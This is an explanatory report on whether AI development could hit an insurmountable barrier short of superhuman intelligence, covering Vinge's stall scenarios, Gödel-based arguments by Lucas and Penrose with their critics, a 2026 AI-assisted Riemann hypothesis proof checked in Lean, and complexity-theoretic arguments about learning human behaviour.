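# Could AI stall short of superhuman intelligence, and what would a stall show about the human mind?

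## What an insurmountable barrier would be

Superhuman AI would outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, not only at single tasks such as chess. No such system exists, although the leading systems of 2026 beat skilled people at some kinds of work and do worse at others. Engineers might build superhuman AI through machine learning, the method behind today's systems, or by copying a human brain into a computer and improving the copy. Most writing on the subject is about how soon either approach will succeed. A smaller literature in logic, philosophy, neuroscience and science fiction is about whether one or both might reach a limit they can never pass, and what that would show about the human mind.

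### The two routes and how each might end

In machine learning, programmers write a training procedure instead of the rules of a task. The procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. A barrier to machine learning would be insurmountable only if no combination of data, training procedure and computing power could produce a model with superhuman intelligence. The failure of one design would not establish such a barrier, because another design might still succeed.

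A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain's structure closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Building one requires recording the structure, down to the neurons and the synapses through which they signal, working out how each part responds to its inputs, and running the model on a computer. If no instrument or machine could do one of those steps, emulation cannot lead to superhuman intelligence. Even a perfect emulation of an ordinary person would only match that person, so exceeding human intelligence would take a further step, such as running the copy faster or altering it.

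In this report, a barrier is a limit on a route to superhuman AI that no amount of additional time, money or ingenuity could overcome. A stall is an observed end or near-end of progress, whatever its cause. A barrier would produce a stall, but so would a shortage of funds. A slow approach is progress that continues at a falling rate and would still reach the goal. Early on, a slow approach can look much like progress toward a barrier. Suppose one technology gains 1 point in its first year, 1/2 in its second, 1/3 in its third and so on, while another gains 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After three years they stand at 1.83 and 1.75. The first has no ceiling and passes 5 points in its 83rd year, but the second never reaches 2.

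### Vernor Vinge and the singularity that does not arrive

The question in its present form owes much to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, and that progress would then move beyond human understanding. He called this event the Singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Later in the essay, he tried to imagine the signs that it was not coming.

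He began with the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, whose arguments against thinking machines he called widely respected. He then turned to hardware. At a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers at the time might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short.

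Computers would close a ten-billion-fold gap in about 33 doublings, or 66 years at one doubling every two years, so the gap alone is not a barrier. Vinge's story of failure therefore also assumes that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would have very powerful machines, none of which ever "woke up". He thought people would probably regard the period as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress.

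The date was wrong, since the levelling was still a scenario for the future when Vinge (2005) returned to the subject in *Talk for USENIX'05*, where he called it "Legacy Software Forever". He thought it could happen because hardware designers run out of inventiveness, or because programmers find that they cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. He also offered a half-joking law that the best possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what software can do. That growth would have no ceiling and would stop only if the hardware stopped improving.

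Vinge (2007) gave the fullest account of this failure in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk to an audience interested in planning over thousands of years. He suggested that a plausible explanation for what he called the "Age of Failed Dreams" was that nobody ever works out how to "do the software", or, for the more mystically inclined, how to "find the soul in the hardware". In this scenario, large software projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Vinge cited existing examples at the FBI and the American tax service. Customers then stop demanding faster chips because no one can exploit them, manufacturers slow down, and materials science research stagnates because it lacks new computers. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails even though there may be no physical obstacle in sight. Data storage and other simple, regular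 structures are the last to stop improving.

Every step in that chain after the first is economic. The chain describes a stall, and whether a barrier caused it depends entirely on why nobody could write the software. The joke about the soul points to a real distinction. People might fail because the right program exists but they never find it, or because no such program exists, and for a long time the two failures would look the same.

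Vinge did not expect either, and told the 2007 audience that he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He presented the alternative as something a good scenario planner should consider, and gave no probabilities. His scenarios are therefore useful as lists of symptoms to watch for, but they are not evidence that a barrier exists.

### Algorithms, Turing machines and functionalism

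Whether there is a program to find depends partly on what programs can do, a question logicians made precise in the 1930s. An algorithm, in their sense, is a procedure with a finite number of exact instructions that yields its result in a finite number of steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) adds that a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, as in long division.

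In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing reduced all such work to an imaginary device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* describes a head over a tape divided into squares, each marked 0 or 1. At each step, the head reads a square, erases it, prints a 0 or 1, moves to a neighbouring square and changes its internal state. Turing also showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. Almost every modern computer is logically a universal machine with a limited tape.

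The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm. It has no generally accepted proof, and Turing thought that all arguments for it were fundamentally appeals to intuition. The best evidence for it is that logicians who started from quite different definitions of "algorithm" found, to their surprise, that they had all picked out the same set of functions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computation in Physical Systems*).

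A task is computable if some algorithm can do it, given enough time and memory. Some tasks are not computable. For example, no Turing machine can always tell, from the description of another Turing machine, whether that machine will ever stop. Other tasks are computable but intractable, because the resources they need grow too fast to supply. One standard test of whether a logical formula is true in every case checks every combination of true and false for its variables, so each added variable doubles the work. At a billion combinations a second, 60 variables take about 36 years and 100 variables take about 40 trillion years.

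The Church-Turing thesis does not show that a computer can simulate a brain, even if a brain is only a physical system following laws. Turing and Church were analysing what a human clerk can do by rote, not what neurons do. The mistake of inferring otherwise is common enough to have a name, the Church-Turing fallacy. In a blog post, *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher reports being astonished to find it in an encyclopedia entry printed under the philosopher's own name.

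The opposite mistake is to conclude that no machine could compute what a Turing machine cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* comes close to this when it states that no computer we could ever build would compute such a function. The encyclopedia's entry on the Church-Turing thesis is more careful. It describes an imaginary machine that performs each step in half the time of the step before, so that it completes infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step takes and can determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops. No one knows how to build such a machine, but if anything rules it out, it is physics and not logic. The same entry says it is an open question whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

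The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that what makes something a thought or a pain is the role it plays in a system, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is, very roughly, whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to produce distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. In people, some pattern of nerve activity plays that role. If something else played it in a Martian built of silicon, the Martian would be in pain too. The main rival among materialists, the identity thesis, holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, which seems to rule out creatures with brains unlike ours having the same mental states.

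If functionalism is true, a copy that preserves all the causal roles has a mind. But functionalism alone does not guarantee that a computer can play those roles. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's early version did include that claim, because he treated a mind as a probabilistic Turing machine, with a table that gives the probability of each possible next state and output for each state and input. Functionalism in general does not require this, and is even compatible with a soul, provided that the soul's states have the right causes and effects. Superhuman AI is a matter of performance, so a machine could outperform everyone at cognitive work whether or not functionalism is true and whether or not the machine has a mind.

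### What could cause a barrier

The possible causes of a permanent halt fall under seven heads.

| Cause | What would end progress | Route affected |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Some necessary part of intelligent work follows no algorithm | Both, on digital computers |
| Computational | The algorithm exists but is intractable | Both |
| Physical | Heat, signal speed or the size of components caps computing power | Both |
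| Biological | The brain depends on detail that nobody can copy | Brain emulation |
| Learning-related | The data lack something essential, or no training method can extract it | Machine learning |
| Economic | The next step costs more than anyone will pay | Both |
| Chosen | Governments or companies decide to stop | Both |

Economic and chosen halts can last a long time without being insurmountable barriers, because more money or a change of mind would end them. The pauses in training that AI companies made during 2026 were chosen halts. Vinge doubted that a deliberate halt could last. He argued in 1993 that each advance brings such a great advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. A step that cost more than the whole world could produce would be a barrier, but the underlying obstacle would be computational or physical.

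A logical barrier would be the strongest kind, since no improvement in digital computers could overcome it. Establishing one requires showing both that some human ability follows no algorithm and that no computable substitute could do the job about as well. Even then, the barrier would apply only to machines limited to algorithms. If brains do something that is not computable, they do it through a physical process, and engineers might in time build a device that uses the same process.

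Computational and physical limits on intelligence certainly exist, but it is uncertain where they fall. The brain reaches human level inside a skull, on the energy a body can supply, so neither physics nor the amount of computation required rules out that level in every material. They might still rule it out in silicon, or rule out going much beyond it.

The biological cause is insurmountable only if the missing detail affects behaviour and is beyond the reach of any possible instrument or model. Detail that is only difficult to record would slow progress without stopping it. In machine learning, an insurmountable barrier is hard to prove. Researchers can fairly easily show that a particular method cannot learn a particular thing from particular data, but it is very hard to show this for methods that nobody has invented yet.

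Barriers on both routes would not rule out superhuman intelligence. Vinge also listed three other routes: networks of computers and their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI.

### Where a barrier could lie

A claim that AI will hit a barrier conveys very little until its author says where. A barrier below human level would permanently leave a large part of ordinary skilled work to people, while one above human level might leave people less capable than machines at almost everything.

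According to Prinz (2013), the philosopher David Chalmers expects in *The Singularity* that AI will reach human level within centuries, exceed it within decades after that (AI+), and eventually go far beyond it (AI++), unless a "defeater" such as a natural disaster or a lack of motivation intervenes. The argument fails if a barrier blocks any of these steps. In an account of the talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a critic complained that Chalmers refused to define the terms. Without definitions, no one can say which step a barrier would block. In this report, human level means performance equal to that of skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. A barrier below human level would therefore have to affect many kinds of work, because machines that failed at only a few odd tasks could still reach that level.

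A barrier exactly at human level would be strange. Vinge assumed that if people can build a machine equal to themselves, they will soon build a better one, and anyone who argues for a barrier here has to explain why it sits at the level humans happen to have reached. Possible reasons are that a copied brain is still a human brain and that a model trained on human writing may inherit the limits of that writing. The barrier would also have to hold however fast the machine ran. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Perhaps it would not, but a good engineer's mind that did a thousand years of thinking in a week would outperform the best humans at a great deal of work.

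Machines just above human level would equal skilled people but not yet the best, and a barrier at that stage would still keep superhuman AI out of reach. A barrier higher up would limit only later progress. Chalmers allows that diminishing returns could create one. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield a 5 per cent gain in the next generation of machines, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If intelligence could be measured on such a scale, these gains would compound to about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. That would prevent runaway growth in intelligence, but any superhuman systems people had already built would remain.

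## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument for a logical barrier is that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no algorithm could establish. It rests on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### The two theorems

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and a set of rules for deriving new statements from old ones. An algorithm can check any proof in such a system by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

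In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert and his followers hoped to find a consistent system that would settle every mathematical question. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem ended that hope. Any consistent formal system that can handle a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement about whole numbers undecided, so that neither the statement nor its negation has a proof. (Gödel's own version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

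Gödel turned statements into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula "0 = 0" then has the codes 1, 2, 1. Gödel used such codes as exponents on successive prime numbers and multiplied the results, which here gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas and gets a number by the same method. "The number p encodes a proof of formula number n" is then a claim about two numbers, much like "p is divisible by n", and the system can express it.

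He then needed a formula about itself. A formula cannot contain its own number, because writing the number in would change the formula. Gödel instead constructed a formula that describes how to build its own number. The philosopher W. V. Quine devised an English sentence that works in a similar way: "has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation. Putting the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces that same sentence. Gödel's formula, which logicians usually call G, amounts to the claim that no number encodes a proof of G in the system.

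If the system proved G, some number would encode the proof. The system could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. Since G means that the system does not prove G, G is true if the system is consistent.

This reasoning establishes only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. Gödel saw that the system can prove this conditional by the same reasoning. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding G as a new axiom only produces a larger system with an unprovable sentence of its own.

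### Lucas and Penrose

Gödel's theorems are relevant to machines because a computer that prints mathematical statements one after another behaves like a formal system whose theorems are those statements. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Suppose some machine reproduces exactly what a human mathematician can establish about numbers.
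2. The machine's output forms the theorems of a formal system, which has its own sentence G.
3. If the machine is consistent, it never prints G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Lucas described this as a contest. Someone who believes that minds are machines offers a particular machine, and Lucas replies with its G. If the opponent adds G to the machine, Lucas replies with the new machine's G. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Other people can see that it is true, and Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but it doesn't follow that their minds are better than his.

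Roger Penrose, the physicist whom Vinge listed among the opponents of thinking machines, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and strengthened it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book, he first concludes that human mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. They might still use an algorithm they cannot identify, or one whose soundness they cannot establish. Penrose tried to rule out those possibilities with a further argument, which he wrote in the first person because it concerns what a reasoner can know about himself.

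1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that I could come to see as certainly true.
2. I know that my own methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Add the statement "I am F" to F as an extra axiom and call the result F′. On the same supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ does not prove it.
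5. I have just worked out, from the supposition that I am F, that this sentence is true. But F′ contains all my reasoning together with that supposition, so F′ should be able to prove whatever I can work out from it.
6. F′ therefore both does and does not prove the sentence. That is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F may be.

This version is harder to dismiss than Lucas's because it doesn't require anyone to inspect F and certify it. Penrose accepted the consequence that the brain must use some physical process no algorithm can reproduce, and he looked for that process in quantum events inside neurons.

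### Whether mathematicians can vouch for themselves

Both arguments assume that mathematicians are sound and know that they are. Turing had questioned this before Lucas wrote. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he granted that every particular machine must fail at some question, but replied that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of similar limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior when a machine gives one, and that a person might outwit one machine without outwitting all machines at once. In a 1947 lecture, he had said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Gödel's theorem limits consistent systems, so a machine that guesses and is sometimes wrong may well print its own Gödel sentence, G.

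Lucas replied that people correct their mistakes when they find them, and Penrose limited his argument to what mathematicians would regard as unassailable after full reflection. But full reflection has failed before. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from laws he took to be purely logical, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that those laws led to a contradiction. Alonzo Church published a system of logic in 1932, and his students proved it inconsistent three years later.

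In *Minds and Machines* (1960), the philosopher Hilary Putnam found a different gap in the argument. The mathematician can prove only that a machine's G is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To assert G, the mathematician must first prove that the machine is consistent, and may be unable to do so if the machine is complicated enough to do everything a mathematician does.

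Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), worked out what remains of Lucas's argument given that gap. Gödel's theorem allows a person to be a Turing machine. Benacerraf remarked that such a person could never obey Socrates's command to know himself, because the theorem prevents him from knowing, of any particular program, both that it is sound and that it generates everything he can prove.

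Penrose had a reply that fits modern AI rather well. Suppose engineers train robots until they can do mathematics. The robots' final state may be too complicated for anyone to follow, but the engineers know the training procedure. That procedure and its inputs determine everything the robots would assert with full confidence, so together they define a formal system that the robots themselves could write down. If the robots also trusted their own judgement completely, they would reach the contradiction.

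Putnam replied in a 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind* that each rule mathematicians rely on could be evident to them while the program that generates all those rules is too complicated for anyone to recognise that it does so. Someone can have a full description of a program without knowing that its output is true. For example, the engineers at an AI company can store every number in a model and still be unable to say whether its next proof will be correct.

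Chalmers took Penrose's later argument more seriously than most critics had, and in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) he argued that its flaw is the claim to know one's own soundness. I find no stronger objection in this literature. Consider a reasoner who is certain that all its beliefs are true and who notices what it believes. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". If the reasoner believed S, then S would be true, because all its beliefs are true, and so it would not believe S. It therefore concludes that it does not believe S. But this conclusion is S, so now it believes S and notices that it does, which contradicts its conclusion. The derivation uses no premise about computers or formal systems, so the reasoner can't avoid the contradiction by denying that minds are machines, but it can by giving up certainty about its own soundness.

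Penrose answered in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (1996) that he needed soundness only for a narrow class of statements, those of the form "this calculation never ends". Chalmers's sentence S is about belief, so it falls outside that class. But so does "I am F", which Penrose's argument uses as an axiom, so the restriction does not clearly answer the objection.

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems. Penrose conceded errors but maintained that correcting them left his conclusion intact. Feferman also objected more generally to comparing a mathematician with a formal system, because formal systems describe finished proofs, whereas mathematicians find proofs through analogy, pictures, guesswork and trial and error. He agreed that this activity does not look mechanical, but he did not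 think that Gödel's theorem helped to show it.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He argued that at least one of two claims must be true: the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human proof could settle them.

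The argument concerns an ideal mathematician who has unlimited time and accepts only truths. If no machine can match this mathematician's output, the mind surpasses machines. If some machine does match it, there is a true sentence G that the machine never prints. The mathematician never proves G either, and cannot refute it because it is true, so G is absolutely unsolvable. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not claim that his theorems proved it.

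The philosopher Peter Koellner tested these arguments in two papers, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized* (2018). He wrote down explicit principles for truth and for what an ideal mathematician can know, and found that they imply Gödel's either-or conclusion but not Lucas's. He used theorems by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson to show that an ideal mathematician could consistently be a machine, and even know it, but could not know which machine. Benacerraf had suggested something close to this fifty years earlier.

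Penrose's later argument needs a broader notion of truth, one that also applies to statements about truth and knowledge. Such statements easily produce paradoxes like "this sentence is false". Koellner built a system that avoids these paradoxes by applying the usual rules only to statements with a determinate truth value. Gödel's conclusion also holds in this system, but Penrose's argument fails because it relies on statements to which the rules do not apply. Someone could still propose other principles under which the argument succeeds, but those principles would have to avoid Chalmers's contradiction.

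Even a successful version of the argument would not rule out superhuman AI. A machine that could never prove its own G might still prove every theorem that mathematicians care about, faster than they can. Whether machines can do that is an empirical question, and a great deal of the evidence appeared in 2026.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The year's results began to attract wide notice when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* is sceptical about what this showed, because a mathematician soon got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. OpenAI might have found it by trying many open problems until the model solved one.

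In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, hours earlier, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

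The Riemann hypothesis itself dates from 1859. It states that the zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If so, the primes thin out about as regularly as they possibly could. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Write σ(n) for the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n from 1 upwards,

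σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ).

For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.32. A computer could test one n after another, and it would eventually find an exception if the hypothesis were false, but the testing would never end if the hypothesis were true. A Gödel sentence has the same form, since it is a claim that no number has a certain property, which a calculation can check for any given number. Until 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was therefore a possible example of the unsolvable truths in Gödel's disjunction.

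On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude over about six weeks. His four-page note, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives his account of who did what. The work started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on counting repeated zeros, which mathematicians detect by differentiation, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a toy problem and steered the work towards a comparable situation for the real one. They then tried to replace repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. By his account, Claude proposed making the chain √X steps long for a sum over the primes up to X.

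Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". We have only Alpöge's word for this division of labour, and he is an Anthropic employee who was writing in the week of the company's stock market debut. But he released the proof in a form that other people's computers could check, so its correctness does not depend on his word.

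That form is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify each step. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, and programmers have written separate versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Volunteers who analysed the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

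The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library. Two organisations that support this work, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the statement.

Its signatories had to rule out several kinds of error. A proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing, so they began with the wording of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib, long before Alpöge's proof existed. Volunteers isolated that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported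 proof. Several checkers then accepted the export, which contained no running code that could interfere with them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log of the tests. It recorded that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Sutherland once told *Scientific American* that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the magazine's later report of the proof, he called the proof "a human triumph" and said that perhaps its most important step was "building a machine that can think" (quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

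Human review has barely started. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt judged the proof very likely correct but wrote that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation. Luke Sernau, another Anthropic researcher, rewrote the proof with colleagues and Claude in about 76,000 lines, but ITHome notes that no mathematician has read that version through either. No journal had published a readable account by December 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its million-dollar prize. The checks also cover a generalised hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions.

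### What the proof changes for Penrose

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Penrose. A program could write out every possible Lean file in order of length, run the checker on each one, and stop when it found a proof of the hypothesis. Because a proof exists, the program would eventually find one. This method would work for every theorem with a formal proof, and Penrose never denied that. His argument concerns truths that a given system cannot prove, and the human judgement that the system's axioms are true. Claude's proof uses only Lean's logic, whose axioms people chose. If that logic is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that cannot be proved in Lean.

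Gödel's second theorem also limits the verification itself. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities describe this guarantee as "relative to set theory". Some such qualification is needed because Lean's logic cannot establish its own consistency. Penrose would say that trust in set theory comes from human understanding. His critics would reply that mathematicians cannot prove its consistency from safer assumptions either, and trust it because they have used it for a long time without finding a contradiction.

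The proof does weaken the informal case that made Penrose's conclusion attractive. In *Shadows of the Mind* he described a chess position in which a wall of pawns guaranteed White a draw. The computer Deep Thought, playing White, captured a rook, opened the wall and lost. Penrose took this to show that computers calculate without understanding. Many people felt similarly about the great open problems, which seemed to need new ideas rather than just more calculation. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying, 35 days before the announcement, that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050.

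Claude cannot have found the proof by blind search. Even if each of the 76,000 lines in the short version allowed only two choices, there would be about 10^22,878 versions to try. Some computable process must have picked out the promising steps, which is much of what people mean by mathematical insight.

A defender of Penrose could still make two replies. The first is that Alpöge chose the direction, so the understanding may have been his. That is hard to reconcile with his admission that he could not follow parts of the result, though only a detailed record of the work could settle how much he contributed. The second is that Claude learned from centuries of human mathematics and may have recombined insights that only people could have had. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the earlier quasi-Riemann proof used many things "that people had toyed with", although his first impression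 of the Riemann proof was that it worked quite differently. The second reply may be right about where the ideas came from, but anyone who makes it accepts that a machine can develop those ideas further than the people who had them did, which is all that superhuman performance in mathematics requires.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for machines, because a checker can immediately determine whether an attempt has succeeded. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond such fields, and that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

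## Arguments that general intelligence cannot be learned or modelled

Penrose's argument depends on a physical process that no algorithm can reproduce, but two more recent arguments do not. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, assumes for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, but still concludes that no one could learn the right program from examples of human behaviour. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith are strict materialists who think that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a brain, or the data to train one.

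### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer named Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The examples come from a probability distribution, D, which describes how often each pairing occurs. Her task, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that responds to new situations roughly as people do.

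To make this exact, they write each situation s as a string of n zeros and ones. Out of a finite set B of possible behaviours, people might show any member of a smaller set Bₛ. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, a program that chooses at random gets it right 1 per cent of the time. Ingenia's program A has to beat chance by a margin ε(n):

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

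The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program in the example would need to be right only 1.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work on every attempt, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are free of errors and bias, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The only other condition is that the program must fit into a given amount of memory. The authors treat Ingenia's difficulty as a lower bound on that of real engineers, who face worse conditions.

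They then prove that her problem is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps exceeds this limit. For n = 10 it takes 1,024 steps, about as many as a method that takes n³, but for n = 100 it takes about 10³⁰ steps, compared with a million. For many important problems, computer scientists know of no method within the limit, and most of them believe that none exists. They usually express this belief as the conjecture P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Nobody has proved it, and the theorem about Ingenia depends on a conjecture of this kind.

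The proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver receives strings of n zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver is promised that one of these is true and must decide which. This is hard because a short program can scramble its input so thoroughly that the labels look random to anyone who doesn't have the program.

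Suppose now that Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it on the puzzle as follows.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on them several times, which yields several programs.
3. Test each program on fresh strings and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does, because the method would almost certainly have found something better than chance.

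All four steps are fast, so Ingenia would have a fast solution to a problem that has none. She therefore cannot have a fast learning method.

The authors conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole. Guest went further in the publicity for the paper, saying in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* that we would run out of natural resources long before we got close. The theorem can't support a claim about resources or decades, because it describes how the work grows as n grows and gives no number of steps for situations of any particular size.

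### Arbitrary data and human data

The larger problem is in step 1. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the strings in the puzzle need not have anything to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour very well might learn nothing from them, and then step 4 gives wrong answers. The proof works only if Ingenia's method can learn from every source of examples. It shows that no fast method learns everything that a fast program can do, which computer scientists have known in roughly that form since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

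Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to image classification. If "situation" is replaced with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "name of the object shown", the same steps show that no one can train a computer to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but researchers did this in 2012. The same steps would also show that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

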